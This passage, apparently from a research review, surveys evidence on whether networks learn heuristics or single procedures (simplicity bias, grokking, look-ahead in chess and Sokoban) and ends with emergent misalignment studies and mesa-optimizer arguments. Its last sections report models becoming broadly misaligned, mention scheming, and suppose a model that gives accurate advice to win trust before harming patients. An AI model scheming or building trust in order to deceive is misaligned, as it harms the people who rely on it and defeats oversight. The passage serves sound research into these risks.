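The bias in an untrained network also carried over to the trained one. Even when the group started an architecture biased toward simplicity from parameters that computed a complex function, gradient descent did not end in a complex solution. However, they worked mostly with small models and did not explain how gradient descent reaches the complex functions that networks sometimes learn.

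In their 2025 paper, Teney and colleagues went on to ask whether simplicity is always the right bias. They used an outer training loop to design a new activation function for each dataset, scoring each function by how well networks using it generalized. The function could take almost any shape, because the loop set its value at about 50 points. On standard image classification, the learned functions performed hardly better than ReLU and were sometimes nearly identical to GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU already in wide use.

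On other tasks, the designed activation functions helped by making networks learn more complex functions. ReLU networks did worse on the same digit images when they had to output the digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, and the new activations made up part of the difference. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change such as the day of the week can abruptly change the right answer, the new activations closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees. Researchers may have settled on components with a simplicity bias because those components suit popular tasks such as image recognition, but they might not suit good planning.

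### Simple features as shortcuts

A bias toward simplicity can produce heuristics directly. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the correct label but differ in complexity. The simple feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates them. In a complex feature, the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so separating them takes four cuts.

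Each example had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, any one of which was enough to classify it perfectly. The trained networks used only the simple feature. When the researchers shuffled that feature among the examples, performance fell to chance, but shuffling all the complex features at once had no effect. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached perfect accuracy with them when the simple one was missing.

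Image networks behaved the same way. The researchers joined a handwritten 0 to photographs of cars and a handwritten 1 to photographs of trucks. Four standard architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less reliable. In another dataset, it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. They scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training data, which is more than the simple feature could account for, so they had probably memorized many of the examples it got wrong. A simple rule plus memorized exceptions has the same structure as the robot's "head toward the destination" rule with its list of exceptions.

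These results can also be read as evidence that training favors compact policies. The networks did not spread their reliance over 50 redundant features, so training won't necessarily use every rule available. But the networks found the simplest cue that worked in training, and such a cue can stop working elsewhere, as "keep moving right" did in CoinRun.

Shah's group also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. A network of this type that relied equally on the simple feature and one complex feature would separate the classes by a wider margin, and so would need a smaller weight norm. Gradient descent nevertheless produced a network that used only the simple feature. The proof covers only a short training run, but it shows that the preference for a small norm, which is exact in linear models, does not determine what a network with hidden layers learns.

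### How more data changes the features

A larger dataset can make a shortcut less attractive. In the theory of Marty and colleagues, introduced earlier, a learner picks the hypothesis $p$ that minimizes

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost.

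The group tested this on images of handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as below or above five. Each image contained three clues. The shape of the digit determined the label, apart from some noise. Its color was easier to use but was linked to the label only in some settings, called environments. Each image also had a small watermark at its edge, chosen from a set of random patterns specific to the environment. A network could use the watermark to tell which environment an image came from, but only by memorizing the patterns.

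Suppose the clues have the following costs.

| Hypothesis based on | Description (bits) | Extra bits per example | Shortest overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 100 | 0.30 | below 4,500 examples |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.10 | 4,500 to 50,000 examples |
| Shape, color and watermark | 5,000 | 0.02 | above 50,000 examples |

More data helps at first, because it makes the learner give up the color shortcut for the shape. Beyond 50,000 examples it does harm, because memorizing watermarks becomes worthwhile and the resulting network may fail in a new environment. As data grows, a preference for compression can therefore favor first a crude rule, then a general one, and then the general one plus a long list of special cases. For the robot, more deliveries would make a planner worth learning in place of "head toward the destination", but would also make the habits of individual shopkeepers worth storing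 if they improve its performance.

### Short programs and simple functions

None of these experiments measures the length of the shortest program that produces the outputs, with no limit on running time. Nobody can compute that length in general, so researchers use stand-ins, such as compressibility or how quickly the output changes, which measure how regular the outputs look. But a short program that runs for a long time can produce outputs that look irregular. For instance, a program of a few lines can print a million binary digits of the square root of 2. An ordinary compression program finds no pattern in these digits, and by the Lempel-Ziv measure they are almost as complex as a million coin tosses.

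Another experiment in *Neural Redshift* separates the two kinds of simplicity almost perfectly. Given a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, the network has to predict whether their sum, divided by a number $M$, leaves a remainder of at most $M/2$. The program is practically the same for any $M$, but with a smaller $M$ the correct answer flips more often as the sum increases. A ReLU network learned the rule for $M = 10$, but for 7 and 4 it fitted all the training data and failed on new lists. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned the networks' bias toward higher complexity. If program length had determined what the ReLU network could learn, it should have learned all three about equally easily.

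Many planning problems resemble the harder versions. A chess program that looks ahead can be short, but moving a single pawn one square may completely change the move it chooses. The output of a rule such as "take an undefended piece" changes much less often. By the measures in these experiments, the rule is the simpler function, even if the two programs are about equally long. A bias toward simple functions could therefore favor heuristics over the planner.

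The delivery robot's planner takes 14,000 bits as a program. Suppose the town is so irregular that the planner's two million bits of turns can only be compressed to 300,000, while "head toward the destination", with enough exceptions to fit every delivery in training, gives turns that compress to 50,000. The planner is the shorter program, but the rule with its exceptions is a much simpler function. This difference disappears when training covers every situation, so the bias toward simple functions favors the heuristics most when training leaves many situations out. That is also when the choice between the planner and the heuristics affects behavior most.

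A planner can still compute a simple function. In a town without missing streets, the shortest route heads toward the destination, so the planner's turns are as regular as the rule's. A model can also plan in small steps. When it writes a chain of thought, it only has to decide at each step which junction to examine next. That decision may be a fairly simple function of the text so far, even if the whole chain carries out a long search. The bias against irregular functions applies to each forward pass, and it may be weakest when the model can spread its reasoning over many passes, which is also when the limit on computation is weakest.

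### Whether the bias counts against mesa-optimizers

People interested in AI alignment have drawn opposite conclusions from *Neural Redshift*. The paper proposes that a network generalizes well when the complexity its architecture prefers matches that of the function it has to learn. If so, the bias is toward a particular level of complexity rather than the shortest possible solution. Some take this as evidence against mesa-optimizers, because they think a mesa-optimizer is unlikely to match the training task's complexity unless the task itself involves optimization.

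The reply is that an architecture only has to be biased toward simpler fits. It will settle on a function of complexity 1 if one fits the data, a function of complexity 2 if none does, and so on. The training data written out in full is also much longer than many mesa-optimizers would be, so comparing their lengths gives no reason to expect that training will avoid mesa-optimizers. Whether the bias comes from the architecture or from gradient descent makes little difference, since it favors the same solutions either way.

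The reply seems right about the source of the bias, and it fits the experiment with remainders, where the ReLU network found a simpler fit than the correct rule. But both arguments compare the complexity of an algorithm with measurements of functions. By Teney's measures, a mesa-optimizer that gives the same outputs as a lookup table has the same complexity as the table, however it works internally. The finding therefore counts against mesa-optimizers only where their outputs would be more irregular than those of some other policy that fits the training data, and it supports them where search produces more regular outputs than the available heuristics do.

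### What a difference of 50 bits is worth

Carlsmith estimates that one goal may take about 50 bits more to point to than another. How much this difference matters depends on how training weighs simplicity. If a solution's probability halves with every extra bit, the longer one is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times less likely. If what matters is how much of the network's capacity a goal uses, 50 parameters out of a trillion are negligible. Even in a network with spare capacity, training could arrive at the shorter solution more often because more parameter settings implement it.

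The factor of $10^{15}$ is uncertain. It assumes $a = 1$ in the bound on probability, and with $a = 0.5$ it falls to $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. The bound also concerns whole functions, and nobody has shown that the same exponent applies to goals inside a large network. Even in the seven-input network, ten billion random draws could not directly confirm a ratio of $10^{15}$. Random sampling also matches SGD only approximately, so the learning rate might matter more than some of the bits.

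The factor also compares a single short solution with a single long one. If $2^{50}$ different solutions are each 50 bits longer and all fit the training data, together they are as likely as the short one. The robot's ten rules were an example, because there were $2^{50}$ equally good lists.

Small differences in performance can also outweigh an advantage in simplicity. For a Bayesian learner with a million examples, a set of rules could cancel a 50-bit simplicity advantage by predicting the right action better by 0.00005 bits per example. Simplicity can therefore decide between two goals that perform equally well in training, but it may have little influence if one of them helps the network even slightly more.

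Experiments could test the exponential reading on a smaller scale. Suppose researchers designed a task on which two goals earn the same reward but one takes ten more bits to represent. If each bit halves the probability and no other solutions interfere, about one training run in a thousand should end with the longer goal. If ten bits are too few to matter, the two goals should appear about equally often. The hard part would be establishing which goal each network had learned and how many bits it took.

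## When networks replace many rules with one procedure

A network that has memorized its training data sometimes goes on to learn a general procedure that replaces the memorized answers. The clearest cases come from small networks trained on arithmetic. Such a network soon solves every training problem but gets most others wrong. After much more training on the same data, it starts to solve the others too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

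### The procedure behind grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. The task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 30 gives 17, because the count returns to 0 after 112. The group trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,800 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems. It quickly fitted all of these but took around 10,000 passes through the training data before it could solve the rest.

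The finished network adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ as follows.

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. Adding 1 to the number moves the point by $k/113$ of a full turn, where $k$ is a fixed whole number called a frequency.
2. It combines the two points using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. This gives the point for $a + b$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$, which is 1 if $c$ is correct and lower otherwise.
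4. It does this for five frequencies and adds up the scores.

The network needs several circles because a single circle can give a wrong answer almost the same score as the correct one. On the circle for $k = 14$, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. On the circle for $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five of the network's frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

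Nanda and colleagues checked their account by deleting parts of the computation. The loss rose sharply when they removed any of the five frequencies from the network's output. When they kept only these frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions worse.

Knowing the frequencies also made it possible to measure how strong the procedure was at each point in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training answers and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, gradient descent built the procedure in small steps, although accuracy on new problems stayed low. That accuracy rose only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the memorized answers faded, so the improvement looked sudden even though the procedure had formed gradually.

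The result depends partly on how training is set up. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to qualitatively different mechanisms for this same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of the circular features to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which features that happen to start from favorable random values come to dominate the others. So a preference for general procedures doesn't determine which one a network will learn.

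### How weight decay favors the general solution

The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (anything that discourages complicated solutions). Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. In their paper, a "circuit" is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into answers, and it is efficient if it can give confident answers with small parameters. Their argument has the following steps.

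1. Even when every training answer is right, the loss falls further if the network becomes more confident. This pushes the parameters up.
2. Weight decay penalizes large parameters and pushes them down.
3. The network can therefore reduce its total loss by relying more on an efficient circuit and less on an inefficient one, even if both give the same answers.
4. A memorizing circuit has to store every new training example, so it needs larger parameters as the dataset grows. A general circuit already gives the right answer to new examples, so it does not.
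5. Above some critical dataset size, the general circuit is the more efficient of the two.

If the general circuit also takes longer to learn, the network memorizes first and generalizes later.

This suggests a way around the obstacle that a planner faces when a simple rule already works. In the calculation with a rule of strength $h$ and a map and map-reader of strengths $a$ and $b$, the map stopped growing once the rule had removed the error. Adding weight decay gives

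$$L = (1 - h - ab)^2 + \delta\,(c\,h^2 + a^2 + b^2),$$

where $\delta$ is the strength of the weight decay and $c$ is how heavily it penalizes the rule compared with each part of the planner. The penalty keeps the rule slightly too weak, which leaves an error of about $\delta c$. This error strengthens the map and its reader, while weight decay weakens them in proportion to $\delta$. They grow if $c$ is greater than about 1.

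Suppose $\delta = 0.001$, $c = 10$, and $a$ and $b$ start equal and small. The rule's error halves more than 100 times before the map doubles in strength. Training therefore seems to have finished long before the planner matters, but the planner eventually supplies about 90% of the output. In general, its eventual share is about $1 - 1/c$.

The rule could also be a list of memorized answers, whose penalty grows with each example. If $c$ is the number of examples divided by 1,000, the general solution never grows with fewer than 1,000 examples. It supplies half the output with 2,000 examples and 90% with 10,000. For small $\delta$, the strength of the weight decay affects how quickly the general solution grows but hardly changes the threshold.

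Varma and colleagues predicted that the critical size would not depend on the strength of weight decay, and they tested this by making networks lose their general solution. They trained networks on every modular addition problem until they were perfect, then continued training on only some of the problems. When they kept fewer than a certain number, accuracy on the omitted problems fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. This threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. The general procedure still fitted the smaller dataset perfectly, but memorizing that dataset took smaller parameters than the general procedure did.

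Near the threshold, a network can also end up with a mixture. The group did 200 training runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly settled at partial accuracy on new problems. One of them reached 83%.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. They suspect gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay's, but weaker. They also note that modular addition has only two clusters of solutions, with nothing in between.

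This second limitation matters more when the choice is between a bag of heuristics and a planner. A memorized answer covers one example, but a heuristic may cover thousands, so a bag of heuristics may need larger parameters only when the data contains new examples that its existing heuristics don't fit. Weight decay therefore gives a strong reason to expect a general procedure to beat memorization on large datasets, but a much weaker reason to expect it to beat good heuristics.

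### Task diversity and longer training

In modular addition, both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so efficiency could decide between them. In other tasks, the more complex solution often fits the data better. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested this case with in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters.

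In one experiment, the model sees a series of balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the type of the next ball. All the training data comes from a fixed set of urns, and the number of urns is called the task diversity. The model can do well either by memorizing the urns and working out which one it is seeing, or by estimating the contents of any urn from the balls drawn so far.

Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%. A new urn produces 60 red balls in 100 draws. The memorizing strategy treats it as the 90% urn and predicts red with a probability of about 0.9, while the general strategy predicts red with a probability of about 0.6. On the training urns, though, the memorizing strategy predicts better, because a few draws are enough to identify the urn and therefore its exact proportion of red balls.

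The transformers behaved like the memorizing strategy when there were few urns and like the general strategy when there were many. This agrees with the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, in which more varied situations favor working out the answer on the spot. With an intermediate number of urns, the transformers were close to the general strategy early in training and moved toward memorization later. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern when transformers had to fit a straight-line relationship or classify items.

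They describe the competition between the strategies with the formula

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta},$$

where the symbols have the following meanings:

- $\eta$ measures how strongly the model favors memorization. The two strategies are equally strong at zero.
- $N$ is the number of training steps.
- $\Delta L$ is how much better the memorizing strategy predicts the training data.
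- $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is how much more complex the memorizing strategy is, with $\beta$ setting how heavily complexity counts.
- $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how quickly evidence from the data builds up.

To estimate complexity, the group wrote each strategy as a program, together with any data it needed, and measured how small standard compression methods could make it. Each added urn lengthens the memorizing program but not the general one. Early in training, the first term of the formula is small, so the simpler strategy wins. As training continues, the memorizing strategy's better fit counts for more and can eventually outweigh its greater complexity.

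Fitting only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ was enough to predict the transformers' outputs very closely, including in conditions left out of the fit. In all three kinds of task, the predicted strength of memorization correlated at 0.98 or higher with how close the transformer actually was to the memorizing strategy.

The formula also predicts when memorization will overtake the general strategy. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives

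$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$, and that doubling the number of urns doubles the complexity term and halves the advantage in prediction. The fraction then becomes four times as large, and the switch comes after 16 times as many steps. In the experiments, the time before the switch grew faster than the number of urns. With very many urns, the two strategies make nearly the same predictions, and Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the switch might then never happen.

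Longer training replaced memorized answers with a general procedure in modular addition, but it replaced a general strategy with memorized urns in the urn task. The results differ because the general procedure for modular addition makes no errors on the training data, so memorization cannot fit that data any better. Similarly, special-case rules cannot improve on a planner that chooses the best action in every training situation. If they earn even slightly more reward than the planner, a long training run could gradually bring them back.

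This is strong evidence for a trade-off between fit and complexity, though it comes from settings where the researchers knew both strategies in advance. The formula predicts the transformers' outputs, not the computation that produces them. Strategies can also cooperate as well as compete. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a model trained for a long time ended up with a hybrid of in-context learning and memorization. In-context learning appeared earlier in training, partly because the hybrid that later displaced it had helped it develop.

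### How language models add

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else. Nikankin and colleagues classified the narrow heuristics these models use for arithmetic and could assign 91% of the most important neurons to recognizable types, such as neurons that respond when both numbers are odd.

To test whether these heuristics produce the answers, they switched them off. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that fit that type by 29 points on average, from 95%. The other heuristics still supported the right answer. They then disabled neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to each problem. In the language model Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

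Pythia showed no sign of anything like grokking. The earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, at step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied on a set of heuristics. That set gradually changed into its final form, and the researchers found no sign of a different mechanism before it or competing with it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about closely related models. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add whole numbers from 0 to 99. All three represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix. They propose that the models combine the two numbers' helices into a helix for the sum and then read off the answer, much as the modular addition network does.

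For 36 + 58, the circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives the last digit, 4. The circle that repeats every 100 gives a position near 94, and the line separates 94 from 194.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran each model on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the model's internal representation of the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct answer by up to 8.34. Inserting only the part that fitted the helix raised it by up to 7.21, so the helix carries most of the information needed for addition. It carried a smaller share for multiplying by 1.5, where the full representation raised the score by up to 7.86 and the helix part by up to 5.16.

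The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 4 is a heuristic in Nikankin's sense, but it could also be responding to a position on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 could be responding to a position on the line. If many such neurons each used part of the same helix, they would look like a bag of heuristics when examined individually and like a single procedure when examined together. This is close to the idea that heuristics can share knowledge, with the helix as the shared representation.

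Researchers still disagree about how much the circles explain. Nikankin and colleagues argue that circular features are only part of a larger mechanism that includes many other heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They found weaker evidence for the helix mechanism in Llama3.1-8B and allow that it may be one of several methods a model uses. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right and Llama3.1-8B got 98%, whereas an exact algorithm would make no mistakes. There may be no single answer to whether these models use many rules or one procedure.

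### Predicting orbits without one law of force

A model can make accurate predictions without having learned the law that generated its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting a sun. It accurately predicted their positions, even in solar systems it had not seen. Newton derived orbits from one law, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The researchers wanted to know whether the transformer had learned something equivalent.

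They trained it a little further to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. This should have been easy if its predictions had been based on Newton's law, but the forces it produced were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described these forces, they got one that made no physical sense and that changed with each slice of the data.

This is an example of a more general test of whether a model has learned the state of some system. The researchers invent a new task whose answers depend only on that state, train the model on a few examples and see how it extends them. In the board game Othello, for instance, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers assign each position a random label of 0 or 1. If the model's learning is organized around positions, it should give the same label to all sequences that lead to the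 same position. Two different positions can also allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues found that the model's learning was organized around which moves are legal next, the distinctions its training task rewarded, rather than positions.

The orbit experiment is better evidence that the network didn't learn Newton's law than that it learned no compact procedure at all. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each orbit was an ellipse. Kepler could predict planetary positions from geometric rules without any concept of force, and the training task didn't require one either. The test was also behavioral, and an earlier behavioral test had wrongly suggested that the Manhattan taxi model lacked a faithful internal street map. Still, the experiment found a different law for each slice of data, as one would expect from separate heuristics, and it shows that a network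 can fail to learn a simple law that underlies its data.

### Learned planning in chess and Sokoban

Researchers can test for planning by looking for representations of future actions inside a network and checking whether they affect its current action. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to Leela Chess Zero. The full program combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves, but the paper studies only the network, which picks a move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

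In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who looks ahead chooses the knight move because it allows the checkmate. If the network does the same, information about h4 should influence its choice of g6.

The researchers created a slightly altered version of each puzzle and copied the network's internal values for one square at a time from the altered version into the original. Copying the values for the third move's square (h4, for example) in the tenth layer lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's square and the altered square, the most important other square had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

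They also found a component in the twelfth layer that often passes information from the square of the third move to that of the first. The amount passed depends on a single number out of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from about 50% to 18%. A simple classifier given some of the network's internal values predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

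Jenner and colleagues selected these puzzles to make look-ahead likely. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that Leela could solve and a weaker network could not. Their results therefore show that a network can learn to look ahead in one pass, but not how often it does so. Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

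*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the same network gets wrong and argues that learned priors can override its look-ahead on them. A network can therefore contain a general procedure that works and still follow learned priors instead, so finding a planner inside it is not enough on its own to predict its behavior.

Planning also appeared in an agent that learned from reward alone. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a Sokoban agent called DRC. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. Its network is recurrent and can apply the same layers several times before each action.

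The group trained simple classifiers to read planning-related concepts from the agent's internal values, then followed how plans formed. When they changed the plans inside the network, the agent's behavior changed too, so the plans help cause its actions. The agent's planning method strongly resembles a search that works forward and backward at the same time, along several paths in parallel. The plans emerged during training at the same time as the agent became able to perform better with extra computation before acting.

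The Sokoban results are better evidence for learned search than the chess results, because the researchers could observe the network forming a plan as well as the information the plan contained. They also contradict the strong view that gradient descent will not produce search unless someone builds it in. But Sokoban layouts vary greatly, which makes the game close to the randomized mazes that Vendrov allowed as an exception.

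### Conditions that favor one procedure

Varied data is the best-supported condition for learning one general procedure. It made memorization less efficient in modular addition and delayed its return in the urn experiments. With enough data, the networks of Nanda and colleagues learned the general solution without a long period of memorization first. But the data has to vary in ways that existing rules can't handle. The language models were trained on vast amounts of varied text and still did arithmetic with methods that are at least partly heuristic.

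Regularization matters most when several solutions fit the data equally well, though it may also help a general strategy to last. Varma and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which in-context learning remained strong with weight decay but gave way to memorized knowledge without it. Larger networks may weaken the preference for simple solutions. As Wurgaft and colleagues widened their transformers' layers, the penalty on complexity fell exponentially and the models memorized more. A developer who makes a network larger without making its tasks more varied could therefore get a model that relies more on special cases.

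The evidence on serial computation is weaker. The Sokoban agent could reuse its layers, and its planning emerged alongside an ability to use extra steps, but this doesn't establish that the extra steps caused it to plan. The chess network did some look-ahead in a single pass. Extra steps probably make long searches possible but not necessary. Longer training has no consistent effect. It helps a general procedure that is slow to learn but fits the data as well as its rivals, and it harms one that fits slightly worse.

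None of this evidence shows that a network has a single goal. The arithmetic and orbit models only made predictions. The chess network and the Sokoban agent chose actions, but each was trained toward only one kind of success, so the experiments could not show whether a planner would serve different goals in different contexts. In Sokoban, the target squares for the boxes change from level to level, so the agent's planning has to take them as input. The delivery robot with one route planner and ten unrelated rules would pass the same tests, because researchers could find its routes inside the network and change where it turned by changing them.

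## Whether separate goals merge into one

A network can use a single planner for ten unrelated goals, so sharing a planner is not enough to merge them into one. Gradient descent could merge them if one goal takes up less of the network than ten and training is sensitive to the difference. The model's own reasoning could also merge them if the model concludes that its goals are all versions of one thing. Researchers have measured something close to merging by gradient descent in language models, while the case for merging by reasoning relies mostly on examples from human life.

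### Narrow and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. When that dataset contains harmful examples from one narrow field, the model often starts to behave badly in other fields too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice may give alarming answers about Hitler or world domination.

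At least two policies fit such a dataset. One is to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave as before. The other is to give bad answers in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, tried to find out why models learn the broad policy. (This is Ed Turner, not the Alex Turner of shard theory.)

Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not help much, since the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With one bad example to twelve good ones, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the narrow task.

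What worked was a penalty on any change in behavior outside medicine. The group minimized

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the loss on the bad medical advice and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's word probabilities in other fields have moved from those of the original model, and is zero if they have not moved at all. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. So the network has room for the narrow policy and can carry it out as well as the broad one, but ordinary training does not find it.

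Some models trained with a weaker penalty seemed only narrowly misaligned, but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. Those models had learned the broad tendency, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to notice. The researchers therefore compared only models that stayed narrow under scaling.

### Norm, loss and stability

The comparison used three kinds of fine-tuning, all applied to layer 24 of a 48-layer model. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to its internal values on every input. A rank-1 adapter computes one number from the input and adds a fixed vector in proportion to it, so it could in principle add nothing when the input isn't medical. A rank-32 adapter has 32 such components, so its effect can depend on the input in more complicated ways.

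To compare efficiency, the researchers scaled each set of fine-tuned parameters up and down and measured the training loss at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solution.

To compare stability, they replaced the fine-tuned parameters $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y,$$

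where $y$ is noise at right angles to $x$. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, the original parameters keep 80% of their strength. The narrow solutions deteriorated faster in every setup.

The researchers also took models that had already learned the narrow policy, removed the penalty and continued training. The models became broadly misaligned again, both with the steering vector and with the adapters. Training may never produce a planner if a simple rule already removes all the error, but here gradient descent moved easily from the narrow solution to the general one.

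The general solution has a lower weight norm, which is one measure of simplicity that training plausibly favors, but it also has a lower loss. Training with no bias toward simplicity would still lead to it, so the result does not isolate a simplicity bias toward one disposition. To do that, researchers would need a case in which the narrow and general solutions fit the training data equally well.

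Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, looked for other solutions without adding a penalty, by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. That agrees with the earlier comparison, although a search over schedules could easily miss a solution that exists.

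Very small datasets were an exception. Soligo and colleagues also obtained narrow models by training repeatedly on about four examples for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 adapter. These models gave bad medical advice much less often. This resembles modular addition, where memorizing was also the more efficient solution for a small dataset.

### Why the broad policy fits better

The broad policy's lower loss on medical questions is odd, since both policies call for the same bad answers there. In the discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow policy has to recognize medical questions, and that rare failures raise the loss sharply. The loss on an answer is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. Suppose the broad model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.51. The narrow model gives the bad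 answer a probability of 0.7 on 95% of the questions, but fails to recognize the other 5% as medical and gives it only 0.01 on those. Its average probability is higher, at about 0.67, but so is its average loss, at 0.57.

The researcher had not yet tested this idea, and one commenter found it hard to believe, because language models are very good at telling whether a question is about medicine, and in doubtful cases a narrow model could assume that it is. The commenter proposed instead that training reaches a good version of a simple policy faster than a good version of a complicated one. If so, the lower loss is itself a result of simplicity.

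Another commenter pointed to how the data was made. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and a model may learn that instruction more easily than the same instruction with a condition attached. In this commenter's experience, changing a model's personality takes less data and training than teaching it to behave differently when, say, a password appears in the prompt. A personality change applies to every input, so the model doesn't have to learn which inputs matter.

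*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* mentions a bias that would have a similar effect. Belrose and Pope note that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change. They treat this as evidence against scheming, which requires a model to change its behavior abruptly once it can get away with it. The same bias would also make a model less likely to have one disposition for medicine and another for everything else.

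All these explanations imply that training disfavors the narrow policy because of the condition limiting it to medical questions. Storing that condition should take almost no capacity, because the model already represents the concept of a medical question. By Carlsmith's estimates, pointing to such a concept takes about 50 bits in a model with a trillion parameters. Yet training led to a policy without the condition. This is some evidence that a difference can be tiny as a share of the network's capacity and still affect which solution training finds.

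However, the original dataset contained no examples from other fields, and the penalty kept the two dispositions apart by giving the model information about how to behave in those fields. A delivery robot that earns rewards in all ten of its contexts gets that kind of information throughout training. The pressure toward a single disposition probably has the most effect in contexts that training leaves out, although a modest amount of good advice from other fields was not enough to counteract it.

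### Dispositions and goals

The evidence that the misaligned models had a compact objective is weak. They gave bad answers to some questions and ordinary answers to others, and the comparison did not test whether they planned toward a goal. A model that aimed to harm patients might give accurate advice for weeks to win their trust, which a model merely disposed to give bad answers would have no reason to do.

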